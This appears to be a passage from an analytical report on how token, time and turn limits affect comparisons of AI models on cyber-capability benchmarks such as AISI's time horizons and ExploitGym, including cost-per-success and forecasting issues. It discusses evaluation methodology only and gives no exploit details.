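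AISI illustrates the relation by saying that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Those examples don't fit its exponent of between 0.7 and 1.0 well. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so that exponent implies 18 to 60 times as many tokens, while going from thousands to millions suggests about 1,000 times as many. The fitted exponent could also be too low, because the data include only tasks that some model solved and so leave out long tasks that needed more tokens than the budget allowed.

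Results on individual tasks can also differ greatly from the average relation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results on six tasks that take experts more than eight hours. With a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. With the same budget, GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The small budget hid a model's ability only in that last case. A fixed budget tends to cut off long tasks first, but some models need far fewer tokens than others for the same work.

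### Progress at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that results from different dates remain comparable, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of leading models on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

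According to AISI, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the horizon at the current frontier from about two hours to about 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, it would be about 2.9 months at 50 million. In a year, the horizon would grow almost sixfold at the smaller budget and about 17-fold at the larger one.

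These figures allow a rough check of the 60% claim. Growth over the year would be 2.9 times as large at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million. Today's leading models gain a factor of seven from the larger budget, so the leading models of a year ago would have gained a factor of about 2.4. That is plausible, since older models gained less in the study with Irregular. The claim is consistent with AISI's other results but remains unconfirmed, because AISI's text includes neither the year-old models' gain nor a separate doubling time for the past year.

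The 14-hour estimate is also less certain than the two-hour one. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI wrote in its earlier report that, without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. The later analysis got a number with a penalised fit, a statistical method that limits extreme estimates, so the result depends partly on the strength of the penalty. There is good evidence that the small budget hides some progress, but 60% is only a rough estimate of how much.

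If tokens were the only obstacle and the power law held, a 20-fold larger budget would increase the length of tasks that models can complete by a factor of 20 to 72. The sevenfold increase is much smaller, which suggests that models also fail long tasks for other reasons. However, the suite has too few long tasks to measure very long horizons.

### When a limit hides progress and when it exaggerates it

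AISI's cyber results suggest that a small budget narrows the gap between generations, but the 300-turn limit appears to have widened the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Both effects are possible. Newer models can solve harder tasks, which often take longer, so a tight limit narrows the gap by removing successes that only the newer model would have had. Newer models also tend to solve easier tasks in fewer steps, so the same limit can widen the gap by stopping only the older model before it finishes.

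Let p be a model's success rate with no limit and L the part of it that the limit removes. The measured difference between two models is then

(p_new − p_old) − (L_new − L_old).

A limit narrows the difference between two models' scores if the newer model loses more points, and widens it if the older one does. The ratio of the scores depends on what fraction of its successes each model loses, so a limit can narrow the difference while increasing the ratio.

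This matters for Astra's lead, because OpenAI has not published what Astra would score without the 300-turn limit. The next table assumes that Sol's true score is the corrected 11.5% and shows three possibilities for Astra. The measured scores, 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, differ by 33.5 points and have a ratio of 7.1.

| Astra with no limit | True difference | True ratio | Effect of the limit |
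|---|---|---|---|
| 39.0% | 27.5 points | 3.4 | Exaggerates both |
| 49.0% | 37.5 points | 4.3 | Understates the difference, exaggerates the ratio |
| 81.5% | 70.0 points | 7.1 | Understates the difference, leaves the ratio correct |

The limit exaggerated the ratio unless Astra would have scored at least 81.5% without it, which seems unlikely. It exaggerated the difference in points only if Astra lost fewer than six points because of it.

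OpenAI reports that Astra uses fewer output tokens than Sol, which is some evidence that Astra hit the limit less often. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra's successful runs on the FrontierCyber tasks were substantially cheaper than Sol's at equal token prices. If that cost includes input tokens, it is better evidence of short runs than output tokens alone, although FrontierCyber contains different tasks.

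ExploitGym's two-hour limit may have narrowed the gap between some models and widened it between others. It lowered Mythos Preview's score but hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6's, so the gap between them shrank. GPT-5.4 averaged 103.5 minutes per task, while GPT-5.5 averaged 69.8. GPT-5.4 probably came close to the limit more often, so part of GPT-5.5's lead over it may come from speed.

### Same budget, same cost or best set-up

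Three ways of comparing an older model with a newer one answer different questions:

| Protocol | What testers hold equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget | Tokens or turns, scaffold and number of attempts | How much more can the newer model do with the same resources? |
| Same cost | Money spent per task | Which model gives a buyer, or an attacker, more for the same money? |
| Best set-up | Nothing except the tasks and grading | How much has the most that anyone can get from a model increased? |

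To track progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. This shows whether one model leads at every budget tested or only when it has plenty of tokens. A comparison at a single budget can even reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example of two invented models.

Testers must also decide how to divide the budget. With 10 million tokens, a model can make one long attempt at a FrontierMath problem or ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts slightly raised the average score across six models, from 62.5% to 65.3%, but lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget. Splitting the same number of tokens into many short attempts can therefore make progress look slower than using them all in one long attempt.

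The ExploitGym results of Wang and colleagues allow an estimate of how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 compare at equal cost. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks at an average of $34.55 per attempt, and GPT-5.4 solved 54 at $25.43. The money spent on GPT-5.5 would buy 1.36 times as many attempts with GPT-5.4, with at most 73 expected successes. GPT-5.5's lead would shrink from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.6, but GPT-5.5 would still be the better buy.

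Prices differ much more between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and The Decoder notes that Mythos Preview's wide lead on ExploitBench came at a very high cost. By Lee and Brumley's averages, one Mythos Preview run costs as much as four GPT-5.5 runs in the plain scaffold or 20 in Codex. Four plain runs would not close the gap in code execution, since GPT-5.5 never achieved code execution in its 123 runs in that scaffold. Twenty Codex runs per bug might narrow the gap, but Lee and Brumley made only three per bug.

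A comparison of best set-ups doesn't depend on prices but, as with ARC-AGI-3, it can favour the model whose set-up received more attention.

Published comparisons can mix these protocols. ExploitGym, for example, gives every model the same time but uses each developer's own scaffold. Cheng and colleagues say that all models on ExploitGym had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received adjusted instructions in an additional file. They don't say what the file contained or how much it helped. The file probably can't explain a rise from 15 successes to 157, but it means the two Claude models did not have exactly the same set-up.

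### ExploitGym scores from different months

Plotting published ExploitGym scores on one line can be misleading, because the time limit changed between May and September 2026 even though the 898 tasks stayed the same.

| Published | Model | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.4 | Two hours | 6.0% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Two hours | 13.4% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | Two hours | 17.5% |
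| May | Claude Mythos Preview | Six hours | Shown only as a rising curve |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 30.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | None | 42.4% |

The score more than doubled from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but part of that rise may come from removing the time limit. If the 36% of GPT-5.5's runs that timed out had succeeded as often as the others, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 21%, and Sol's lead would shrink from 17 points to nine. The tasks that timed out were probably harder than average, so its score without the limit may be lower than 21%. Only rerunning GPT-5.5 without the limit would show how much of the rise came from the new model.

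Two tests with the same two-hour limit may allow different amounts of work. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI ran ExploitGym with limits of two and six hours on a test service that was faster than its public one. It then converted the times to the speed it expected of the public service, and some runs came out longer than the limits. Sol would therefore have got less done in two hours on the public service than it did in the two-hour test.

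The September table also lists 30.4% for a less restricted version of Claude Fable 5.1, almost the same as Sol's 30.3%. OpenAI says it removed the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol but doesn't say what time limit, if any, applied to the Claude models. If they still had one, the two scores were measured under unequal conditions.

Readers often can't check whether limits match, because the sources don't state them. Of the 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 69% stated no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit. Some of those tests may not have had such a limit, but readers can't tell which ones.

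On ExploitGym, a longer limit helps some models much more than others, so no single conversion factor between limits would be right for all of them. The benchmark is therefore poorly suited to the method statisticians often use when they change how they measure something, which is to run the old and new methods side by side for a while and use the overlap to join the two series.

### Thresholds, forecasts and sudden jumps

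Developers and governments set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In judging whether a model has reached one, the comparison between generations matters less than how far the newest model's score falls short of its maximum capability. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, 5.4 in this example. If the threshold were 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, but a tester who stopped at 2 million would report that it was far below the threshold.

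A threshold should therefore specify a budget as well as a score. AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve new tasks. A low success rate is better evidence that a model lacks an ability if the rate has stopped rising as the budget grows.

Forecasts can go wrong in two ways, because the budget affects both the current level and the growth rate. Suppose someone uses AISI's figures to predict when models will have an 80% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week:

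| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 4.7 months | 20 months |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 4.7 months | 7 months |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 2.9 months | 4.5 months |

Most of the difference comes from the starting level, so correcting only the growth rate would leave the forecast far too late for models with large budgets. None of these is a reliable prediction. AISI doesn't offer its trend as a forecast, and the suite has no 40-hour tasks. Combining old scores from small budgets with new scores from large ones causes the opposite error, because the change in budget looks like faster progress.

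The same mistake can make ability appear to jump, but Mythos Preview's improvement at writing exploits is probably real. Cheng and colleagues describe it as a step change, and Epoch AI also concludes from a combined cyber index that it was a big jump. ExploitGym's two-hour limit can't have created the gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, because it mainly held back Mythos Preview. At AISI's constant budget of 2.5 million tokens, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the earlier trend, though AISI is unsure whether they mark a new, faster one.

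The size of the jump depends on which older model is used for comparison. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 10.5 times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, its predecessor from Anthropic. But it solved only 2.9 times as many as GPT-5.4, the best earlier model in the test, which OpenAI released a month before Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and might have solved more without the time limit.

Tests that are too easy can hide a jump in capability until a harder test appears. Epoch AI notes that many benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores, which made a large gap hard to see. Irregular's results show the same effect. Astra scored 100% and Sol 94% on simple network attacks, but on ten longer attack scenarios Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%.

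A model can also change without getting a new name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one did better. It was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview's abilities to people discussing an earlier version. Comparisons should therefore state the version as well as the limits.

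### The cost of testing old models again

The most direct way to compare generations is to rerun the older models under the new limits, but this can be expensive. GPT-5.5's original ExploitGym test cost about $31,000. If every run lasted six hours, rerunning the about 323 tasks that hit the two-hour limit would cost about $58,000 at the same rate per minute, and probably more because calls get more expensive as the context grows.

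Shorter tasks are much cheaper to run. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five runs on each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, or $36,000 for ten models. A government institute can afford that every few months, but a small university group may not be able to.

Irregular calculates the cost per success at several limits by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. A larger budget lowers this cost at first because more runs finish, but eventually raises it because the remaining runs are mostly stuck. AISI recommends finding the budget where the cost per success is lowest. That budget makes sense for a buyer, but it can be too low for a safety test because some runs succeed only with a larger one.

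Once a developer has withdrawn an older model, testers can't pay for new runs of it unless it is an open-weight model they have downloaded. For other models, they need to set generous budgets and keep complete records while the model is still available, because saved runs can only replace tests with smaller budgets.
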